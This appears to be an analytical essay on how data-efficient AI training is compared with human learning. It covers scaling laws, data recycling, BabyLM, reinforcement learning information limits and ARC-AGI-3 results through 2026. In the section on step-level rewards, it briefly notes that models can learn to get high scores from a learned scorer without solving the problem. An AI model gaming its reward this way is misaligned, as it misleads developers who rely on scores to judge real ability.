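So Patel's factor of ten may be much too low for the models people actually use. Most of the difference comes from undoing the over-training, which wouldn't take an infinite model. By the same formula, a compute-optimal model a little over four times as large could reach the same loss with 16 to 38 times less data. It would be cheaper to train but more expensive to run, so companies over-train smaller models instead, and that choice accounts for some of the reported gap between models and people.

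The saving is hard to estimate because the estimates of model size and over-training are inconsistent. The usual reading of the Chinchilla results is that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with five trillion parameters would then need 100 trillion tokens, which is within the range Patel thinks leading models receive, so by that count they aren't over-trained. The hundredfold figure makes sense if one counts only the parameters used on each token, which can be a small share of the total in a mixture-of-experts model. But the idle parameters still help, because different tokens use different experts. The real saving is probably between the last two columns.

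The formula itself is another source of doubt, because it was fitted to models far smaller than today's, each of which saw its data only once. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the original method and found that its advice on balancing model size and data holds up well. Qin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the formula's predictions remained accurate for heavily over-trained models.

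The most important assumption here is that size and data contribute separately. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which they interact. On one large collection of training runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting models larger than those used for fitting (0.47 against 1.48). On the most distant predictions, the two errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46. If size and data interact, a larger model could in principle get more from each token than the derivation allows, but it could also get less. Size and data also interact in a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, and with that formula the same calculation gives a saving of only a little over a factor of two.

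### Is the car's computer too small?

The case for larger models may be strongest in driving, where the network has to fit in the vehicle. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is about 1/3,000 the number of synapses in the brain. Leading language models run on clusters of chips with about 70 times as much memory as the car computer.

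If driving follows a law like Chinchilla's, a model of fixed size can never get its loss below $E + A/N^a$, however many miles it trains on. As it nears that floor, each further improvement takes vastly more data. If a model were trained on 10,000 times more data than suits its size, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with 7,000 to 28,000 times less data. That range includes 7,700, the ratio of Tesla's supervised driving to a learner's 50 hours of driving plus the 16 years of life before it. It is far below 14 million, the ratio when only the 50 hours are counted.

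This argument exposes a real weakness in using fleet mileage as evidence about learning algorithms. However, the constants above come from text, and driving may have quite different ones. The limit also applies only to the network in the car, so researchers could still try Byrnes's proposed comparison with a much larger network and a simulated car. One defender of the hardware argument gives about 60% odds that a model needing over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied real driving. If those two years were nonstop, they would still be 350 times a learner's practice, so even on this view a larger computer only narrows the gap.

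### Reading the same text again

A developer who has enough computing power to train on more text than is available can train on the same text repeatedly. According to an often-cited 2023 study, up to about four passes are nearly as good as new data, but the benefit drops quickly after that. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, too many passes increased the loss because the models were memorizing the text.

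They fixed this mainly with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and makes it harder for a model to memorize details. Their larger models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, forming an ensemble. Each model picks up different patterns, and an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. By extrapolation, an ensemble of unlimited models of unlimited size would match the ordinary method with 5.17 times less data.

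A single 300-million-parameter model trained to copy an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so much of this gain is available without running all eight models. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method with 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. This is the most encouraging result for adding a skill to a trained model, but part of the improvement may reflect a weak standard method, and the result covers only one subject, which has plenty of good text.

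Qin and colleagues measured how such gains change with scale. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, then added up to 120 billion tokens of repeated or paraphrased text. They replaced $D$ in the Chinchilla formula with

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D + \eta D'$$

where $D'$ is now the amount of recycled text and $\eta$ is how much one recycled token is worth compared with a fresh one. At first $\eta$ is close to one. As the recycled text piles up it falls towards zero, so the total benefit levels off.

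The limit on what repetition can add depends on the model and the corpus. For a model of 600 million parameters with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their scaling law implies that endless repetition helps at most as much as fresh data about four times the size of the corpus. If the same law held for a ten-trillion-token corpus, far beyond anything they trained on, repetition would help only as much as fresh data about a quarter the size of the corpus. The benefit of paraphrasing shrinks even faster with scale. Paraphrasing beats repetition for the smallest models, but the law predicts that it does next to nothing for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

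Recycling helps most when the corpus is small, which is encouraging for the comparison with people, who learn from small corpora. But a method that quintuples the value of 200 million tokens can't be expected to do the same for the trillions of tokens that leading models now use.

### Writing new text from old

A developer can also have a model write new text based on the old. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started from 200 million tokens and trained models of 300 million parameters. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each document helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. The gain rose to 1.64 times when they joined all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", and to 1.80 times when they instead inserted passages of reasoning that explained how each part of the document led to the next. These gains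 added to the benefit from ensembles.

Another model wrote the new text. It had 8 billion parameters and had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have passed to the smaller model. The researchers think the gains don't come only from this, and point to other work in which models improved by training on text they had generated themselves. Still, the 1.80 figure doesn't account for the larger model's help.

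### Training on artificial patterns first

A bolder idea is to build useful habits into a model before training it on language. In early 2026, researchers trained transformers on sequences from cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change according to a hidden local rule, before training them on text. To predict the next grid, a model has to infer the rule from earlier grids, which resembles what it must later do with text. Training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million tokens of these sequences first lowered its perplexity on text by 5.7% (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). Other groups reported gains from strings of nested brackets. If this worked well, it would be an easy substitute for evolution, since a program can generate as many patterns as needed.

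*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) re-examined the idea and found a much smaller benefit. It first reproduced a gain of 5.4% with the original setup, then changed the random starting values of the model's token vectors. The versions with and without artificial patterns both improved, but the one without them improved more, which closed the gap.

They also compared the methods at equal computation, because time spent on patterns could have gone into more training on text. More training on text gave equal or lower validation loss every time, in runs of up to 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. The loss was lower even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to keep repeating them. The models also forgot the patterns once training on language began. Mixing the patterns in throughout prevented this but didn't noticeably improve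 the models' predictions of text.

One finding does favour the idea. Adding the artificial patterns without reducing training on text helped models that had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of language, roughly the amount a child gets. The benefit was no longer measurable at a billion tokens.

### Models with a child's amount of language

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests such methods directly. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 12, or on at most 10 million in a smaller division. Since 2025 the rules have also capped the total number of words used in training, counting repeats, at a billion in the larger division and 100 million in the smaller.

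Grammar has turned out to be easier for models to learn than other language skills. The main grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here" and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as Llama 70B, which has hundreds of times more parameters and trained on vastly more text. The entries still fell short of both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Another paper at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant.

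Progress has also been slow. In the 2025 competition, no new model in the 100-million-word division beat the previous year's winning method. The best new model scored 39.0 overall, compared with 43.5 for the earlier method.

The 2026 figures are similar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75% in the larger division as of early May, whereas individual people score about 89%.

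In the smaller division, a model developed by an automated research system held first place on 8 September, with an overall score of 42.25 (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, the paper describing it, reports that the leaderboard's top models scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. After ten million words of text, these models do fairly well on grammar but perform close to chance on how objects behave. Toddlers show the opposite pattern, which fits the earlier suggestion that the kind of experience matters as well as the amount.

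Charpentier and colleagues tried to test the models by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, but gave up because models trained on so little data don't reliably learn from their input. They cite earlier work in which the attention patterns needed for this in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning is the form of learning in which large models come closest to people, and so far it seems to need 10 to 25 times more language than a person gets in childhood and adolescence.

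BabyLM isn't a fair test of what unlimited computation could do. The organizers' own reference models have between 31 million and 124 million parameters, most entrants are academics with small budgets, and the methods of Kim and colleagues would break the competition's limit on repeating training data. But the competition does show that several years of work on architecture, training objectives and the order of the data haven't produced a model that learns as much from a child's amount of text as a child learns while growing up.

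### Has pre-training become more efficient?

Patel and Han asked what has driven progress in pre-training since 2019. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public training dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit to a huge, carefully filtered crawl of the web. They trained small models on the combinations of recipe and dataset and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

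Better data made training 12 times more efficient by 2025, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The 2019 recipe would therefore need 3.7 times as much computation as the 2025 one to get the same score from the same text. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) attributes the improvement in data mainly to better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, although Patel's study with Han didn't test synthetic text.

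These are savings in computation, and the savings in data are smaller. A compute-optimal developer with a larger budget increases model size and data in about equal proportion, so the number of tokens grows with the square root of the computation. A 3.7-fold saving in computation therefore reduces the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.9. If that is right, six years of published work on architectures, optimizers and training settings roughly halved the data a small model needs. The larger gain came from giving models better examples rather than from getting them to learn more from a given example.

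Patel and Han give several reasons to treat this finding cautiously. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes. Many improvements to model design matter mainly because they stop large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of the measured progress may come either from data quality or from a handful of changes whose benefit grows with scale. The best-known earlier estimate of total progress was about threefold a year, whereas Patel and Han measured 1.57-fold. AI companies may also have better unpublished methods. But if those methods made learning from data a thousand times more efficient, it would be hard to explain why the same companies spend so much on getting more data.

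### If the gains multiplied

The table lists the gains that might remain, measured by how much less data a model would need to reach the same loss.

| Change | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growing from compute-optimal to infinite size | 7 to 8.5 | Formula |
| Undoing hundredfold over-training | 16 to 38 | Formula, if the estimate of over-training is right |
| Repetition, weight decay and ensembles | 5.17 | 200 million tokens, extrapolated to unlimited computation |
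| Synthetic documents | 1.8 | 200 million tokens, 300 million parameters |
| Artificial patterns first | None at equal computation | Up to 881 million parameters |

Without the over-training, these multiply to between 65 and 80, which would shrink a gap of 50,000 to 500,000 times in words to between 600 and 7,500 times. With the over-training, they multiply to between 1,300 and 3,000, which would leave a gap of 16 to 380 times, much smaller than Patel's calculation suggests. Counting what people see and hear as well puts the initial gap at 100 to 10,000 times, which the product with over-training would nearly or completely close.

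The real total is probably much lower. The figure of 5.17 already assumes models of unlimited size, so multiplying it by the formula's saving counts part of the gain twice. The two gains from recycled text come from a corpus of 200 million tokens, and Qin and colleagues found that such gains shrink as models and corpora grow. The synthetic documents depend on a model that was trained on trillions of tokens.

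Patel and Han's results show that multiplying separately measured gains can greatly overstate the combined gain. Measured separately, better data and better recipes were worth factors of 12 and 3.7, which multiply to about 44. When they compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, they found a gain of 1.57 times per year, or only about 15 times over the six years.

Loss is also an imperfect common scale. People are worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next token, yet they understand far more from far less text. A method could therefore match a leading model's loss with a hundredth of the data and still lack whatever lets a person read a chapter and use it the next day. These figures also cover only pre-training. Much of what developers now pay for is data and practice for particular skills, where how much a model learns depends on how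 it uses its own attempts.

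## How much does a model learn from each reinforcement learning attempt?

When a program checks an attempt and returns only pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit of information from the result, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning has still made models much better at mathematics and programming, often within a few hundred training steps.

### Learning from a group of attempts

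The most widely studied method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before GRPO was to train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt was likely to go. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the model's attempts with one another.

The training program picks a question and has the model answer it $G$ times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then works out how far each reward lies from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

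$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets a weight of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. In proportion to these weights, the program changes the model to make every token of the successful attempt more likely and every token of the failures slightly less likely. It limits the size of the change so that one lucky attempt can't alter the model too much. Then the model makes fresh attempts at new questions.

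All the tokens in an attempt get the same weight. If the model spent 3,000 tokens on a dead end before it found the answer, training reinforces the dead end too. Dead ends also occur in failed attempts, so this error averages out, but only over many attempts.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability of such a wasted group as

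$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At one success in a thousand, a group of eight has a 99.2% chance of teaching nothing. In one training run with groups of four, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups and found that 69% gave no signal.

Developers can keep sampling until a group contains both a success and a failure. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), this takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts on average, where $p$ is the model's success rate. That is 3 attempts if the model succeeds half the time and 1,000 if it succeeds once in a thousand. Developers can also score attempts against a fixed standard instead of the group's average, so that even a group of eight failures makes the model less likely to repeat what it tried. On school mathematics problems with groups of four, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward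 GRPO* reports a score of 73.8% with a fixed standard and 28.4% with the group average. With groups of eight, the difference was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a full-size run. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run went through its questions 1.6 times, or about 26 attempts per question. That is well below the hundreds to thousands per task that Patel gives in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, but the run used about 208,000 questions, far more than any AIME competitor works through.

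### Counting the bits

A pass-or-fail result tells a learner most when it is hardest to predict. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Seeing the right answer is worth $-\log_2 p$ bits, which grows as the answer becomes more surprising.

| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer | Attempts needed for one success and one failure |
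|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 17 | 100,000 |

The third column assumes there is only one right answer.

Patel argued from this comparison in 2025 that reinforcement learning is informative only late in learning a task. If scaling laws hold, each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computation. Going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10 takes four tenfold rises, and throughout them a pass-or-fail result carries less than half a bit of information. This is one reason developers buy so many worked examples from experts. The argument also explains why it helps to give a model problems in order of difficulty, and why game-playing programs learn so well from playing themselves, since an equal opponent keeps the success rate near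 a half.

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pre-training and reinforcement learning provide per unit of computation. He estimates that each token gives about 3 bits for most of pre-training, because a decent model can already guess much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token reasoning attempt gives at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Long tasks with tools may take a million tokens per attempt, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pre-training for the same computation, and that the gap will grow as developers train on longer tasks.

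The right-or-wrong results of the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run contain at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 670 kilobytes. The base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each is about 5.5 terabytes.

As Ord points out, these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less from ordinary text. Some of that text is also of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord's ratio also concerns computation rather than sample efficiency. A company can generate another 10,000 tokens for pennies, so any shortage would be of good tasks with reliable checkers. The table's bits per attempt matter more for comparing models with people.

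### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which is hard to explain given how few bits of information it provides. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord and Patel, suggests that these bits are all about succeeding at the task, whereas most of the bits in text concern other things, such as which of two synonyms comes next. As evidence, it notes that a model trained to imitate its own successful attempts improves less than one trained by reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

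The same explanation implies that a few thousand well-targeted bits of information can take a model from sometimes succeeding to usually succeeding, but can't teach it a language. Developers therefore often add ordinary training on task-like data before starting reinforcement learning.

The essay calls this speculative, but a 2025 experiment by Yiping Wang and colleagues fits it well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, repeatedly on a single mathematics problem. Its score on a test of 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,200 problems instead. The model soon solved the training problem nearly every time, but its test score kept rising long after that.

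One problem can't teach a model that much mathematics, so most of the skill must have come from pre-training. Much of the gain came from better formatting rather than more skill. The base model often failed to present its answers in the form the checker expected, and the researchers estimate that fixing this accounts for all but 8.6 of the 37.6 points. The model also made hundreds of thousands of attempts at that problem, so it didn't learn from a single try.

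In another 2025 experiment, researchers gave a larger model from the same family random rewards, which contain no information about the task. Its score on the same test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Rapid gains by these Qwen models are therefore weak evidence that models learn quickly from reinforcement learning, because the gains mostly reflect abilities the base model already had and training brought out.

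### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only draws out existing skills, then pre-training sets the limit on what a model can do. Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning adds new skills in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts. The base models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's output did add new lines of reasoning.

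Other researchers replied that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve if it runs for long enough, or that it combines old skills into new ones. The measure may also count a base model's lucky guesses as solved problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Chess is a cleaner test because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives each legal move before and after training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning about positions, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of good moves the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it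 more often raised the correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move the model already preferred. The larger models got better at solving a puzzle in one attempt, but the share they solved within 16 attempts hardly changed.

The results for language models are similarly mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, the models usually scored higher on mathematics tests with one attempt but lower with 1,024. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the 14-billion-parameter model had rarely solved, that model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

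Cheng and colleagues also sorted the larger model's solutions to 240 questions by approach. After reinforcement learning, the model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after reinforcement learning used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that the approach was new to the model. If the base model uses an approach in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 will miss it about 44% of the time.

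In a simplified mathematical model, Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves. A change in that range therefore doesn't by itself show whether training created a new strategy. These experiments also used smaller models and shorter runs than those at leading companies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success on the training tasks rising steadily with more reinforcement learning, whether the model gets one attempt or 16, but gives no exact figures.

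Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A model that would find a method once in 10,000 attempts has it only in a technical sense, and training that makes the method routine adds something useful. Sample efficiency depends on how long the model takes to find the method for the first time, which is about $1/p$ attempts if each attempt has probability $p$ of finding it. A student can skip this wait because a teacher shows them the method once.

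### Getting more from each attempt

Someone who fails a driving test learns far more than one bit of information, because the examiner lists the faults and the learner remembers mistakes such as pulling out in front of a bus. Several methods try to give models this kind of feedback.

One way to learn more from each attempt is to reward individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning, and each token's weight depends on the scores from that point on. A dead end no longer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Amrith Setlur and colleagues reported in 2024 that rewarding each step by how much it raised the chance of eventual success made reinforcement learning 5 to 6 times more sample-efficient. However, running the scoring model takes computation that could have gone into more attempts. *Where Should RL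 Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) examines this trade-off. A model can also learn to get high scores without solving the problem. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek avoided learned scorers on reasoning tasks for this reason.

GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, uses written feedback. A language model reads the record of an attempt, including any error messages, writes what went wrong, and proposes a better prompt. The program keeps the prompts that work best and repeats the process. GEPA beat GRPO by up to 20 percentage points and used up to 35 times fewer attempts. It does not change the model's weights, so everything it learns has to fit into a prompt.

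In on-policy distillation, a student model makes an attempt and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for every token of it. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, so the student gets detailed corrections to its own mistakes. Alibaba reported in 2025 that this brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 maths exam in 1,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to bring the same model to 67.6%. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, estimated that distilling a skill from a teacher that had learned it by reinforcement learning took 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning had. But distillation doesn't help discover new skills, because the teacher has to learn them first.

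Self-distillation doesn't need a stronger teacher. Jonas Hübotter and colleagues published a method in January 2026 in which a model makes an attempt, then recomputes the probability of each token in it with feedback added to its input, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. The feedback improves the model's assessment of each token, and training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. On hard problems with pass-or-fail rewards, the method needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find a solution equally often. It is perhaps the closest of these methods to how a person learns from a mistake, because it trains into the weights what the model has just learned from its input.

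A model could also practise in a learned simulator, which would require fewer real attempts but more computation. These savings can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different tasks and baselines. If a model makes 300 to 1,000 attempts at a task that a student practises once or twice, even a 35-fold saving would leave it making about 4 to 30 times as many attempts as the student. It would also still need many more different tasks than the student.

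### What the scaling curves show

Researchers have begun to measure how performance changes as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to fit the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R$ is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, $R_0$ is its starting value, and $C$ is the computation spent. The curve is S-shaped, where $A$ is the upper limit on $R$, $B$ sets the steepness, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run accurately predicted $R$ over the next 50,000.

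The ceiling depends on how developers train the model. In one set of experiments, calculating the final layer's output at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised it, whereas several popular refinements only helped the model approach the same ceiling sooner. A larger model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning computation.

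Far below the ceiling, the curve looks like a straight line when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If that number is 10, going from 50% to 80% takes 1,000 times as much computation. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the curve and the straight line to their first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

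Developers can use extra computation to add problems as well as to make more attempts at each one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the computing budget and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when the total number of attempts per step stayed the same.

Networks that start from scratch improve in a similar way. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two games, StarPilot and Craftax. They ranked the networks with Elo scores, as in chess, by comparing their results on the same levels. On StarPilot, ten times more computation added about 241 points, which on the usual chess scale means beating the earlier network on about 80% of levels. The best way to use that computation was to make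 the network 2.8 times larger and give it 3.6 times as much experience. They doubt that every environment has a scaling law, because on Craftax the best network size didn't rise steadily with computation.

Pre-training affects how much a language model learns from each attempt. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with a lower loss after pre-training were better at puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more games improved faster as the computation grew. They found the same pattern with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. In experiments with 63 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models also learned more from the same number of mathematics problems, but the benefit of additional size shrank as the models grew.

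## Do current models learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people?

The best models now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as the median person. As recently as March 2026, no leading model could get far in these games.

### How the games work

A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

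The designers wanted each game to be new even to someone who had played the others. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they checked pairs of games for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also tested the games with random players. They wanted random play to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the opening levels, which luck can sometimes solve.

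Only 25 of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models over the internet, and another 55 for a competition whose entries run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. Keeping them hidden prevents developers from training on the test itself, though they can still train on games of the same kind.

### Who sets the human standard?

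Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it in April 2026. ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each game once. The baseline for each level is now the median number of moves among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of finishers is even.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its baseline was the second-best player's performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this gave luck too much influence. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice with no way to judge it, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution. One lucky person could therefore set a standard that good reasoning couldn't match.

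Each level's baseline excludes people who didn't finish that level. In the published records of the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end of the game. Everyone who tried r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 people completed bp35, so the baseline for bp35's last level comes from two people.

If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

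$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the baseline number of moves by the number the model took, then squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because otherwise a model that took twice as many moves would score 50%. An unfinished level scores zero, and no level can score more than 115%.

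Later levels count for more, with the second level worth twice as much as the first, the third worth three times as much, and so on. Suppose someone plays the first four levels of a six-level game at exactly the baseline pace and then gets stuck. Their score is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4}{1+2+3+4+5+6} = \frac{10}{21} \approx 48\%.$$

That is also OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score on the public games. A score of 100% means finishing every level at about the pace of a typical finisher, which most testers didn't manage.

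momom2, a forum writer, makes a related complaint about the headline at launch, which was that humans could solve 100% of the games while AI scored below 1%. The post calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to produce a striking contrast. It is true that the two numbers measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, and ARC Prize revised or dropped games that failed this test. The AI figure is an efficiency score, on which the average person would also have fallen well short of 100%.

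But the scoring doesn't explain why the models did so badly in March. To save money, ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the human baseline on a level, so any level it finished earned at least 4%. The best model at the time scored 0.5%, so it can have finished at most an eighth of the levels, weighting later levels more heavily as the score does. It was failing to learn most of the games, rather than learning them slowly.

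### From below 1% to 100%

The first system to make some progress was a small network, not a language model. It learned which actions would change the picture, and it won a preview competition in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It did this largely by exploring until it came across a winning combination.

At the full launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below Opus 4.6's score.

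Scores began to rise in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. About two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It translated some puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without prompting. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between moves.

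*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning kept, the first model to do so. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, at 81.2%.

| Model | Month of release or test (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
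| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table. The table doesn't list the harness, but it gives the higher of the two scores for the other recent models.

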